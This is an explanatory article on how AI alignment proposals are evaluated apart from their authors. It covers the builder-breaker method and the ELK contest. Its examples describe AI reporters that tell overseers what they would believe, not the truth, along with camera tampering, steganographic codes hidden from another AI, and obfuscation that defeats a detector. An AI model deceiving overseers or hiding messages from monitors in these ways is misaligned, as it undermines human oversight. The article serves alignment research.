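# How alignment proposals are judged independently of their authors

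## Why an alignment proposal is hard to judge apart from its author

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The field exists because engineers train modern AI systems instead of writing their behaviour by hand. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system's answers score well. The resulting system can act as though it had goals, but engineers have no reliable way to identify or set them. Researchers have proposed many remedies, most of them from a handful of laboratories and non-profits, and the people best placed to judge a proposal have often written it themselves or work on a competing one.

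### Proposals and agendas

An alignment proposal is a stated method or plan for making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. For example, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, and training rewards whichever persuades the judge. The hope is that lies are easier to expose than to defend, so a person could get true answers from systems that know far more than the person does.

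A research agenda is a longer programme of work built on a shared view of the alignment problem, usually tied to a group or laboratory. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that the researcher Paul Christiano founded in 2021, has one. ARC wants formal explanations of why a neural network behaves as it does, derived from the network's inner workings, and it hopes to use them to build systems that stay aligned as they grow more powerful. Its current step is much more modest. ARC is trying to beat random sampling, which means learning more about a network's outputs by analysing the network than by running it on random inputs. Anyone with a computer could check whether a method does that, but a judge of the agenda also has to take a view on whether doing it leads to aligned AI.

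### When nobody can try it and see

People usually judge a method by using it and seeing what happens, but many alignment proposals concern systems that do not exist yet, above all AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. In *Alignment needs empirical evidence*, the AI researcher Beren (2022) describes an argument then common in the field. It holds that nobody could safely experiment on such a system until alignment is solved, which might take decades, so researchers must solve alignment in advance, mostly through reasoning and theory. Beren accepts that this difficulty is real but doubts that the approach will work, because most fields without a steady supply of new evidence made no progress.

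Others think the problem is less unusual. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* grants that people cannot safely try their techniques on a superintelligence, which makes it harder to verify that safety research has any value. But it argues that safety research differs less from other kinds of research than it seems to. On either view, anyone who has to decide this year whether to fund, adopt or abandon a plan for future systems will be relying largely on arguments.

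How hard it is to judge an alignment proposal apart from its author depends largely on the kind of work. The most useful account of this is Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. Carlsmith asks whether AI systems could take over alignment research, which depends on whether anyone could tell their good research from their bad. Most of what he says also applies to research by humans.

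Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. Some work can be judged by whether a clear number improves. A little alignment research is like this, since researchers can count how often a model flatters its users, change the training, and count again. Other work is what he calls normal science, where a judge asks whether an experiment was interesting, whether the hypothesis fits the data, what new predictions it makes, and whether the mathematics is right. Those questions are fuzzier, but people have a fairly strong record of answering them. Carlsmith credits that record to regular contact with experiment and the formal checking methods of mathematics, and he notes that sciences are harder to evaluate where either is scarce. Neuroscientists, for example, have limited experimental access to the brain, and economists often cannot run controlled experiments.

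He calls work that has neither support "conceptual research". People think about it, argue and form opinions, but no later result shows who was right. His standard cases are philosophy and futurism, where he thinks the human record is pretty weak and disagreements last far longer than in the empirical sciences. Much alignment work is also conceptual: criticism of methods that nobody can test yet, attempts to define agency or intelligence precisely, overall strategies, and threat models, which are accounts of what could go wrong and how. His examples include the original debate paper and Google DeepMind's 2025 document on its general approach to safety.

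By Carlsmith's definition, research is conceptual to the extent that no test can inform a verdict on it before somebody needs one, regardless of how abstract the thinking is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it does not count as conceptual research because it made predictions that astronomers could check. Research can also change category as tests become possible. Carlsmith observes that as AI systems have become more capable, researchers have begun to test ideas about debate-like supervision and deceptive AI that were once purely theoretical.

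This partly answers Beren's worry. Testing debate on today's models gives evidence about those models, but it takes further argument to extend the results to much more capable systems. Carlsmith makes a related point about safety cases (structured arguments that a given system is safe to use), which he considers partly conceptual because someone has to combine many separate experimental findings into one assessment of risk. Proofs have a similar limit. A reader can check that a theorem about honest systems follows from its assumptions, but it takes argument to show that the theorem's definition of honesty matches the kind people wanted.

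People also disagree about how much the untestable part matters. Carlsmith has met some who think conceptual work is basically the only alignment research that counts and others who think it is basically irrelevant. He expects safe superintelligence to require a lot of it, but he is cautiously optimistic that a nearer goal, an AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the top human experts, will not require major conceptual advances. If he is right, the hardest proposals to judge are not the most urgent ones. But his view is itself a conceptual claim, so checking it involves all the difficulties just described.

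### How the author gets into the verdict

Carlsmith also distinguishes between evaluating the output, meaning the research itself, and evaluating the process that produced it. For example, most readers of a string theory textbook cannot check its equations, but they can find out that physics professors wrote it, which is decent evidence that it is accurate. Most real judgements use both kinds of evidence, and the process counts for more when the judge is less able to evaluate the output.

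Judging human research by the process that produced it largely means judging the author. One should therefore expect the author's name to weigh most in conceptual work, where output is hardest to assess. This is reasonable, since a careful person with a good record is more likely to have produced something sound, and a reader cannot reconstruct a year of someone else's thinking in an afternoon. But a reputation for care and sincerity is weak evidence that a particular plan works, and careful, sincere people in alignment flatly contradict each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment, has complained that effective altruism, the philanthropic movement close to much of the field, spent ten years arguing over which person to believe, him or Paul Christiano. Carlsmith raises the same difficulty when he points out that if the standard is the work of top human experts, one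 has to ask according to whom. Researchers have since tried to measure how far the experts disagree.

Authors influence how their proposals are judged through more than their reputation. Before anyone judges a proposal, its author has decided what it is supposed to protect against and what would count as success. Groups differ enormously on this. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is dissatisfied with a method if it can see any plausible way the method would eventually break down, so it can reject most ideas on paper. ARC admits that this approach may miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic AI models. A laboratory team that trains a model and reports a measured drop in bad behaviour is applying a different standard, and a method can easily meet that standard but fail ARC's.

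The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has a still more pessimistic threat model. MIRI is a Berkeley non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. It spent years on the mathematical foundations of alignment and now mainly warns the public and governments. It holds that human extinction is the default outcome of building smarter-than-human AI and that development should stop until someone has solved alignment. A judge who accepts this view will learn little from a good result on a present-day chatbot, while a judge from a company that ships chatbots may find the same result very encouraging. Both may be reasoning well, but their verdicts depend largely on threat models they chose before reading the proposal. Because threat models are themselves conceptual research, there is no experiment available to show which judge chose correctly.

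It also matters who the judges are. For much of the field's short life, the nearest thing to a common venue has been the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI alignment. Its builders launched it under its present name in October 2018. They explained, in reasoning preserved on effective altruism's main discussion site, the EA Forum, that in an earlier era they might have put their effort into a journal or a conference, but an online forum promised faster and more comprehensive peer review. A dedicated Alignment Journal came years later. The team behind LessWrong, an older and broader discussion site, runs the Alignment Forum. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome and FAQ*, everything posted there also appears on LessWrong, and members can promote LessWrong posts to the Alignment Forum.

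Members therefore act as gatekeepers. The AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, an older guide for newcomers, put their number at about 50 to 100 and described them as researchers at institutions such as OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI and ARC, together with their collaborators. They could post without review and decide which outsiders' work to promote. Outsiders could write on LessWrong and hope a member noticed, but the members judging their work mostly worked for the organisations whose ideas were under discussion.

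*The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021) describes a researcher being refused membership after what the researcher calls a long and opaque process. The researcher had just co-written a survey summarizing 70 papers, which appeared on the Forum under both co-writers' names, but could not reply to the comments beneath it. One person's complaint cannot show that the Forum judged proposals badly, and a high bar for membership can be defended because members serve more as curators than as authors. The episode does show that the Forum treated a contributor's standing separately from their work, so a person could have work accepted there and still be unable to join the discussion of it.

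The funder that matters most in this history is Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell (2017) and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving (2025) in November 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy puts its total giving at more than $4 billion, with AI safety as one cause among several. Its share of an alignment organisation's funding could be very large. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry, Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more than $14.7 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given just under $900,000 and Effective Altruism Funds a little more than $670,000, so Open Philanthropy supplied about nine-tenths of the three funders' total. ARC, then a year old, had received over $260,000 from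 Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center* entry.

These sums show how much can depend on one funder's opinion, though they don't prove that a grant officer was a friend of an applicant or that any grant was a mistake. The AI Alignment Forum guide listed Open Philanthropy, MIRI and ARC among the institutions whose researchers were members, so the funder's staff and the people it funded were reading, commenting on and promoting work on the same small forum.

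Experts also move between writing proposals and evaluating or overseeing AI work. Christiano ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, founded ARC, served as technical lead at the US government's AI Safety Institute and its successor, and now directs ARC while advising that successor. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. Each appointment makes sense, since few people know the subject as well. But he has now written proposals, evaluated AI models for the government, and overseen a company whose researchers write proposals of their own. Requiring judges to have no ties at all would exclude most of the field's experts.

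### Four questions to put to any procedure

People have tried to loosen these ties through methods such as staged attacks on a proposal, prize contests, anonymous reviews and experiments by outside teams. These procedures look so different that comparing them requires a fixed set of questions. The four below follow from the routes just described and are not an established standard in the field.

1. Who sets the criterion? It may be the author, the judge, or an organiser who fixed it before seeing any entries. Taking the choice away from the author removes one source of bias, but a criterion from a rival school can be just as loaded, because it may build in a threat model that the author rejects.

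2. Who judges? Colleagues, competitors, paid specialists from neighbouring fields and AI models are all candidates. Competence and independence pull against each other here. The people who grasp a proposal fastest are usually those closest to it, while an outsider may need weeks to learn the background and may still miss the point.

3. What does the judge know about the author? A name is the obvious item, and an organiser can hide it. Employer, track record and allegiance to a school matter as well, and in a field this small a reader may recognise all of them from the vocabulary and the favourite examples. What the rules conceal and what the judge has guessed can be quite different.

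4. What is published? An organiser may release only the name of a winner, or may release every entry with the verdicts and the reasons for them. If only the verdict comes out, the public has to trust the judge in place of the author. Reasons allow a third party to check the verdict, and the rejected proposals allow a check on whether the judges threw out something good.

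## The builder-breaker exercise

In a builder-breaker exercise, one side proposes a method and the other describes a case in which it fails, and they continue until one side is stuck. Paul Christiano described taking both sides himself in a 2021 post, *My research methodology*. He thinks of an alignment algorithm that might work, tries to tell a plausible story about how it goes wrong, and then looks for a better algorithm. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the two roles "builder" and "breaker" in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which works through a series of rounds.

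The exercise requires no laboratory or access to models. It also removes much of the usual deference to well-known authors, because someone who has never met Christiano can show that his proposal fails by describing a case he missed.

### How a round works

The exercise starts with an AI system that developers would want to build because it works well, but that might not do what they intend. The builder has to find a way to train a safe system that is about as capable and cheap. Christiano lets the breaker win by showing either that the new system might strategically deceive people and resist correction, or that it would cost so much more that developers would build the unsafe one anyway.

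Christiano and colleagues divide a round into five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case, meaning a way the AI and the people training it might work, in which the strategy could fail.
3. The builder says what kind of AI the training should produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad AI that the same training could produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the case is implausible, either by asking for more details until the story contradicts itself or by showing that the training would produce the good AI after all.

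If the builder wins the argument, the breaker needs a new case. If the breaker wins, the builder needs a new strategy.

The players leave out most of the detail at first. The builder might start with a single line, such as "use only the labels people are sure about", which covers many strategies, and the breaker looks for one case that defeats all of them. The builder has to be more specific only if the breaker gets stuck. The added detail helps the breaker, since it is easier to find fault with a concrete algorithm. Both players should be able to fill in more detail whenever someone asks. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a mathematician who leaves a proof informal because she expects she could formalise it.

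Christiano would be happy for the exercise to end in either of two ways. The better ending is an algorithm precise enough to program, for which nobody can tell a failure story. Researchers should then build it and see how it works in practice. He expects some convincing arguments and a few years of people trying and failing to find a plausible failure, rather than a proof of safety. The other ending is a set of failure stories that covers every algorithm anyone can think of. He would then try to combine them into a general account of why alignment might be impossible, which would at least show what the fundamental difficulty is.

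### The worst-case standard

ARC rejects a proposal if it has one plausible failure, however unlikely, and Christiano follows this worst-case standard. Few working technologies would meet it, so it needs some justification.

His main worry is that a method relying on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could work well for years, then fail soon after the systems become able to. Christiano and colleagues fear that there would be little warning and little time afterwards to develop a replacement. They therefore want strategies that work no matter how far developers scale up their models or what those models learn.

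He also thinks the standard makes research faster. It is usually easier to think of one story in which an algorithm fails than to work out how it would behave in practice. Very simple imaginary cases also become useful, because an algorithm that has to work in every case has to work in those too. Christiano and colleagues say they can test many training strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement and test one.

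Christiano thinks the worst-case problem might be easier than the practical one. Practical alignment looks to him like a messy engineering problem, while the worst-case version looks more like theoretical computer science, where researchers surprisingly often either solve a problem or find a clear reason why they can't. He put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only experimental work would matter, so he wanted people to do theoretical and experimental work in parallel.

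Christiano concedes a weakness in the comparison with computer science. A theorist who claims that an algorithm runs slowly on a particular graph can write down the whole graph for others to check, but nobody can write down a whole world in which an AI deceives its developers. Christiano says that early cryptographers also worked with loose stories about how someone might learn a secret, and gradually arrived at exact definitions. But most of computer science gets through that stage quickly, and alignment researchers are still in it.

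### The diamond in the vault

The best-known game is about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training an AI to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. Christiano and colleagues illustrate it with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras, sensors and traps.

The AI uses a predictor, a model that forecasts what the camera will show next, given the current view and a possible sequence of actions. People judge some of these forecast videos, and a second model learns to predict their judgements. The AI then searches through many sequences of actions and carries out one whose forecast the second model rates highly.

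Some of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might end with a thief swapping the diamond for a fake, or with someone tampering with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there. In either case, the video would still appear to show the diamond. But to forecast the tampered camera's video correctly, the predictor must in some sense have calculated that the tampering would happen, which the owners would want to know. The builder therefore adds a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

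The builder's first strategy is to train the reporter on easy cases. In these cases, a weak AI runs the vault, so people can understand everything that happens and any tampering is obvious. People answer questions about what they saw, and training rewards the reporter for matching their answers. The builder hopes that the reporter will keep answering truthfully when the cases get harder. Christiano and colleagues found this plausible at first sight because the predictor already contains the facts, so the natural way for the reporter to answer might be to translate them into human language.

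The breaker then describes a test case. Suppose the predictor represents the world as a large network of linked facts, and people do too, but with different facts. The predictor might keep track of what is at each point in space, while people think about "the diamond" and "the thief". Training could then produce either of two reporters:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's facts into human terms. It checks which points in space contain a diamond and reports whether any of them are in the room.
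- The human simulator looks only at the actions and the forecast video. It works out what a person would believe after seeing them and gives that as its answer.

To see why the two score equally, write *t(x)* for the true answer in situation *x* and *h(x)* for the answer a person would give after watching the video. People supply the training answers, so the correct response according to the training data is always *h(x)*. The human simulator gives *h(x)* every time and makes no errors. The direct translator gives *t(x)*, as long as the predictor has understood the situation. But the builder deliberately chose situations in which people get the answer right, so *t(x) = h(x)* throughout the training data and the direct translator makes no errors either. They come apart only when someone fools the camera:

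| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put (in training) | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it in full view (in training) | No diamond | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video (not in training) | A diamond | No | Yes |

More data of the same kind would not help. Mistakes in the data would make things worse, because training would reward the human simulator for copying a person's wrong answers and penalise the direct translator for giving the right ones. Christiano and colleagues claim only that nobody has given a good reason why training wouldn't produce the human simulator, which is enough to reject the proposal under the worst-case standard.

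Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since turned this counterexample into a theorem. They define an honest answer as the one the AI itself considers most probable. They suppose that whoever marks the AI's answers makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. They prove that if the training method does not favor any one of the AIs that perform perfectly in training, it may produce one that gives whatever answer the marker would believe. If the marker does make mistakes during training, and the AI can learn their pattern, every sufficiently capable AI will end up giving the answers the marker would believe.

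The paper's title is stronger than its result. The theorem doesn't cover training methods that choose between AIs by examining their inner workings, and it doesn't estimate how likely the bad outcome is. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the theorem doesn't address the mismatch between human and machine concepts, on which the ELK authors spent most of their effort.

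The builder next proposes getting better training data from a trusted human operator, who runs the vault and tries to fool human observers. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person could find. The operator finds three and exploits one of them. An observer thinks of three others, sees no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator knows what really happened and supplies the right answer. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right, so training now favors the direct translator.

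The breaker replies with a better human simulator. The reporter could work out what a very patient person would conclude after checking for all hundred flaws, rather than imitate one hurried observer. That person would spot flaw number 9, so both reporters again match the operator's answers. But if the AI later found an attack that depends on a fact about transistors that no human knows, even a patient person would see nothing wrong, and the reporter would say that the diamond is safe.

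In later rounds, the builder suggests using AI assistants to teach people whatever the predictor knows, and the breaker answers that this might take far more computing power than training the predictor did. The builder then suggests penalising complicated reporters, since simulating a person's whole view of the world seems more complicated than translating a few concepts. The breaker points out that a person's view of the world stays the same size while the predictor's can keep growing, so translation could eventually become more complicated than simulation.

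Some breaks are less decisive. When the builder proposed penalising reporters that use a lot of computing time, Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that a cleverly chosen dataset would favour the direct translator.

### Who decides what is plausible

A reader doesn't need to know Christiano's record to see that a patient observer would notice flaw number 9. But much of the game depends on which cases somebody judges plausible enough to count. In the ELK report, the same three authors played the builder, the breaker and the referee.

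Christiano and colleagues restricted what counts as a counterexample. The breaker has to argue that the AI understood the question, that its answer was unambiguously wrong, and that it knew this. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake makes a good counterexample, but one who replaces its atoms one at a time over many years does not, because that is a borderline case of robbery. They also declined to consider a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", because they thought ordinary training techniques would prevent it. This is sensible, but it is a judgement about how real training behaves, and Christiano adopted the worst-case standard hoping to avoid relying on such judgements.

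The plausibility check sometimes catches a bad counterexample. In *My research methodology*, Christiano tells a failure story about an AI that predicts everything by simulating the world atom by atom. The story was impossible, because the computer running the simulation would be part of the world it had to simulate. He dropped that version but found that the same problem arose if the AI merely used concepts simpler than ours or alien to us, so he again treated the proposal as broken. He included the example partly to show how loosely he was willing to interpret "plausible".

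The comments on that post show how much the method depends on the judgment of the person evaluating the proposal. One commenter pointed out that the method becomes ordinary paranoia if the standard of plausibility is loose, and a check on typical cases if it is strict. Christiano replied that the standard didn't need to be precise. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked how to tell when a failure story was good enough to justify looking for a new algorithm. Christiano said he considered a story plausible until someone proved it implausible, which he called "a pretty low bar".

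Shah was thinking of iterated amplification, a family of methods in which AI assistants help people judge work that they couldn't judge alone. Christiano had spent years on it. Early critics had doubted that it could handle translation between two languages if the people involved knew only one of them. Shah thought that Christiano's later reason for looking elsewhere was mostly a clearer statement of the same objection, and he asked what had changed. Christiano answered that he could probably always have told a story about how amplification might fail, and that there is no clean line between making big changes to an algorithm and replacing it. Under the rules of the exercise, one good failure story is enough to rule out a proposal, but Christiano kept working on amplification even though he had at least one.

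### Opponents or partners?

A referee matters less if neither player is trying to win. The alignment researcher Abram Demski argues in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* that it is better to see the game as cooperative. Both players want a plan that avoids catastrophe, and the breaker guards against accepting a bad plan while the builder guards against rejecting a good one.

Demski's breaker looks for the counterexample that rules out as many similar proposals as possible, rather than using any available flaw to win. The breaker makes fiddly technical objections only when the plan otherwise looks sound, so such an objection should encourage the builder.

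Demski also thinks people can play without the worst-case standard. The builder can then claim just that a plan will probably work, as long as they state the assumptions behind that probability. Suppose a plan fails only if every one of a series of coin flips comes up tails. With ten flips, the chance of that is about one in a thousand, which may be too high if the result would be a catastrophe. With billions of flips, the builder can ignore the breaker's objection. Probabilities like these would settle many arguments about plausibility, but only when someone can estimate them, and nobody has a good estimate of how often training would produce a human simulator.

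Demski also thinks outsiders often mistake the breaker's moves for predictions. According to him, alignment researchers claim only that rewards alone cannot rule out an AI that wants to seize control of its own reward signal, so a plan needs some other reason to think this won't happen. Someone new to the field might conclude that the researchers are sure an AI trained with rewards will do this.

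Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, objected in the comments that the game makes people assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". In his example, developers take a model that has already learned about the world from existing data and reward it for approaching diamonds. A breaker would say that the model might come to care about the reward process instead. Turner thought this might well be false. If the earliest rewards strengthen the model's interest in diamonds, it might never develop one in the reward process. He granted that he could be wrong, but he thought that experiments could narrow the question. A builder who treats the breaker's objection as final will give up on simple reward training and design something complicated to avoid a danger that may not exist.

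Demski answered that the rules already allow for this. If the breaker identifies a testable assumption, the builder's next move can be to test it. Turner accepted the point and said he was criticizing the game as he remembered people playing it.

They still disagreed about how much such a test would tell them. Demski admitted to a bias against such experiments because he didn't see how to extend results from today's models to far more capable ones with much confidence. He compared it to guessing what the land looks like over the next hill by examining this side. He also suspected that a large enough network would contain the beginnings of both motives from the start, so training would have to favour the right one. Turner replied that the same argument would count against any training objective, even a perfect one, and that Demski didn't seem to believe that conclusion.

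Turner's criticism of how people play the game has some merit. Christiano and colleagues do rule out a solution as soon as they find any case in which it fails. But they also recommend keeping the failed strategies as options for experimenters to try, and using the counterexamples to decide what to measure. After ARC's proposals failed, Christiano returned to the same vault, diamond and cameras in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. He looked for a way to distinguish a forecast in which the diamond really stays from one in which it only appears to.

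*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses the counterexample's contrast between the direct translator and the human simulator to motivate an experimental method. The researchers train a language model under several strengths of oversight, and hope that in use it will answer as though an ideal evaluator were checking. A strict breaker could object that the model might only learn what people imagine an ideal evaluator would say. That would be a good reason not to trust the method with a superintelligence, but it shouldn't prevent researchers from running the experiment.

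### Public games and training exercises

In his post, Demski asks readers to play the game with the whole problem of avoiding an AI catastrophe instead of a single part of it. Once they have a vague but plausible plan in plain English, they try to define the terms that must be clear before anyone could judge it properly. He recommends doing this before choosing a specialism, since a solution to one sub-problem may not fit into any overall plan. A 2023 exercise on the EA Forum used the game to build intuitions about AI risk. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, ran "alignment game tree" workshops at MATS, a training programme for people entering the field. A game tree is a diagram of the possible moves in a game and the possible replies to each.

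The most public version began in January 2022, when the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was offering $5,000 to $50,000 for new builder strategies. Under *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a strategy had to survive all the published counterexamples, so that the breaker would need a new one. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, urged people to take part in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*. ARC mainly wanted to find people to hire, but Karnofsky thought that others would learn a lot from playing what he called the "ELK game".

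He liked the game because researchers in alignment theory have no natural way to tell whether an insight matters, so they can easily spend years on what he called "fake progress". In ARC's game an idea fails as soon as someone finds a way it could fail, and the researchers can expect to see proposals and counterexamples every day. The game also suited beginners, because there was little earlier research to read and they only had to come up with one plausible move, which could fail like all the moves before it. But he expected most players to spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules, and thought many people would lack the background to follow them at all.

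Karnofsky's own experience is some evidence that a non-specialist can improve how experts examine a proposal. While reviewing a draft of the ELK report, he asked why a few extremely basic steps it mentioned wouldn't solve the problem. The authors had assumed readers would see why and hadn't explained it, so they changed the text. Another naive question, after publication, led them to clarify the rules slightly. But Karnofsky had close ties to ARC. He helped run Open Philanthropy, which funded ARC and employed Ajeya Cotra, one of the report's three authors, and he thought highly of ARC's researchers.

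## The prize for eliciting latent knowledge

In the ELK contest, members of the public played the builder, while the Alignment Research Center (ARC) played the breaker and decided who had won. Entrants had until 15 February 2022 to propose a way to train the reporter, the model that answers questions about the diamond in the vault. The training had to make the reporter report what the AI knows rather than what a person watching the video would believe.

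### What an entry had to do

ARC promised $5,000 for any proposal that it needed a new counterexample to break, even if the proposal did not solve the problem. It promised $50,000 for a proposal it had not considered before, if the proposal looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. It offered sums in between for promising ideas that it had already had, and for entries that contained a new counterexample or otherwise clarified the problem. The largest prize in ARC's announcement is $50,000, although some secondary accounts mention one of $100,000.

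ARC also listed nine features of a hard case. A strategy had to work when all nine held at once, unless the entrant could show that some were impossible or contradicted each other. The features concern two models of the world, the predictor's and the human's. The human's model includes everything people could learn with as much AI help as was practical.

1. Translating the predictor's facts into human terms can be arbitrarily complicated.
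2. The human's model is simpler than the predictor's, by an arbitrarily large margin.
3. Translation can take any amount of computing, because each human concept depends on a large part of the predictor's model.
4. Working out what a person would believe takes far less computing than translation.
5. A model can sometimes tell what a person will believe before it can tell what is true.
6. The predictor's model is huge but has a very short description, in the way that a few physical laws can describe an enormous simulation.
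7. The predictor foresees some tampering that would not look suspicious to a person.
8. After some tampering, nothing anyone does will reveal that anything is wrong.
9. The tampering that people can't detect has nothing recognisable in common with the tampering they can.

These features rule out easy solutions, such as penalising reporters that are complicated or slow. A builder can't rely on the reporter learning from the thefts that people catch, because the thefts they miss may look nothing like those.

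ARC could add to the list of counterexamples during the contest. If several people sent in similar ideas, it could post the idea with a counterexample that every later entry had to address. A proposal that could have won $5,000 in January might therefore win nothing if it was submitted in February. ARC had begun by paying $11,000 to four people for ideas they had already suggested and adding the relevant counterexamples to the list.

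ARC warned that its rules weren't fully precise and that it would award prizes at its discretion. Entrants could email an outline and, if ARC had time, find out whether it was likely to qualify. ARC also told entrants it suspected that better training data would never be enough, and that a solution would have to reward or penalise something about the reporter's inner workings. It would hold proposals that relied only on the reporter's behaviour to a higher standard.

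### Who won

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judged the entries that arrived before 14 January separately. Its *ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022) reports 30 distinct proposals from 25 people and $70,000 paid in prizes. ARC counted eight winners, although its list has only seven different names. Either way, about three in ten entrants won a prize. The largest, $20,000, went to Sam Marks.

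By the end of the contest, the Alignment Research Center had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000:

| Result | Number | Share of proposals | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize of $5,000 to $20,000 | 32 | 16% | $250,000 |
| Honourable mention of $1,000 | 24 | 12% | $24,000 |
| Nothing | 141 | 72% | None |

These shares are approximate because they count one proposal for each award. ARC had said it wouldn't pay people separately for each proposal, so the share of entrants who won something was probably larger than the share of proposals that did. The average prize was about $7,800, and nobody received the $50,000.

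The first 30 proposals earned about $2,300 each on average. If the final total includes the first round, as it appears to, the other 167 earned about $1,200 each. Later entrants may have had weaker ideas, or ideas that someone else had already submitted. ARC may also have judged them more strictly, since it admitted that its standards were slightly inconsistent between the two halves of the contest.

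ARC would also have given $15,000 to Holden Karnofsky, but he was ineligible because he sat on its board. Only Marks won more than that in the first round. This could mean that a non-specialist who worked hard at the game could do as well as almost anyone, or that it helped to know how ARC's researchers thought. The rules did not hide entrants' names, and ARC knew whose proposal it was judging, so the result fits both explanations.

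Another recipient, David Dalrymple, who posts as Davidad, received $5,000 for an idea that predated the contest, but he thought Scott Viteri deserved part of the money. In a comment on the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) first-round results, Dalrymple estimated that he would have been about half as likely to have the idea if he hadn't read an earlier comment by Viteri. He had therefore suggested that ARC give Viteri a quarter of the prize, and he believed it had done so.

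Dalrymple got this fraction from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit that averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined the work. If Viteri comes first, he adds nothing, because Dalrymple isn't there to have the idea. If he comes second, he raises the chance of the idea from 50% to 100%. The average of zero and 50% is 25%. Viteri also won $10,000 for his own proposal. Most winners had no such calculation, and it can be hard to say who had an idea first when researchers work out their ideas in public comment threads.

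### A reporter that another AI can use

One of the simplest ideas in the contest was to reward reporters for giving varied answers, specifically answers that change when the predictor's internal state changes. A builder might do this because, of the direct translator and the human simulator, only the direct translator changes its answers when a thief fakes the video.

The breaker replies with a reporter that randomly picks one of the worlds a person would consider possible after seeing the video, and then describes that world. It uses the predictor's internal state as its source of randomness. Its answers vary a great deal but have nothing to do with what happened. ARC had already published this counterexample, so the best entries of this kind received only honourable mentions.

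Several entrants tried to fix this by rewarding useful answers instead of varied ones. They would add a second AI that uses the reporter's answers to do a task. Usually the task is to guess the numbers inside the predictor, but in some versions it is to predict what the camera will show next or to defend the sensors against tampering. The better the second AI does, the more training rewards the reporter. Honest answers seem a good way to help because they put a lot of information about the situation into a simple form. Random answers might contain the same information, but a second AI with limited computing power could find it very hard to extract.

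The breaker's first reply is steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. The reporter could say "The diamond is in the room" to signal one thing and "Yes, the diamond is there" to signal another. Both sentences mean the same thing to a person, but the second AI can learn the code. The reporter could also hide a message in its answers to questions that people can't check. Suppose the true answer to such a question is "no" nine times out of ten. An honest answer then carries about half a bit of information on average, because the second AI could usually have guessed it. If the reporter ignores the truth and uses "yes" and "no" as code, each answer can carry a whole bit, so training would favour the code over honest answers.

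ARC thought a reporter would practically always have some way to do this. Assuming that it did added little to the hard case ARC had already described. A proposal that failed for this reason earned at most a mention.

Entrants had two main repairs. The first was to remove differences in wording, or ask only questions with a few possible answers, so that phrasing couldn't carry a code. The second was to require the answers to be consistent with each other, so that the reporter couldn't fabricate each one separately. To send a message, the reporter would then have to construct a whole coherent world that matches the video and encode the message in the choice of world, which might take far too much computing to be worthwhile.

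The breaker then needs a case in which the reporter can easily use its answers as a code. ARC's extreme example is a fact about the dark side of the moon. No other answer depends on it, so the reporter can give any answer about it and stay consistent. The builder can stop asking about the moon, but some relevant facts are just as unconstrained. If a person thinks that someone may have tampered with the camera, the video can't settle many questions, including whether anyone did. The reporter could then use its answer to that question as part of the code, although that is where the owners most need an honest answer.

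ARC said it could imagine cases in which this was possible, but didn't claim that it always would be. It considered assuming such a case to be substantial extra pessimism, so a proposal that failed only on this assumption won a prize. Whether the prize was $1,000 or at least $5,000 depended on ARC's opinion of how much more pessimistic the breaker had to be.

### Other families of proposals

ARC grouped about 90% of the submissions by the counterexamples they failed on. Most were attempts to find a difference between the human simulator and the direct translator that training could penalise.

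To predict what people will believe, the human simulator needs some model of how they think. A detector that reads the reporter's internal state might find that model, so one entrant, who received a mention, proposed training such a detector and penalising the reporter whenever it succeeded. The breaker replies with a human simulator scrambled to hide the model from the detector. Cryptographers widely consider it plausible that one could scramble a program so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing beyond what running it would, which they call indistinguishability obfuscation.

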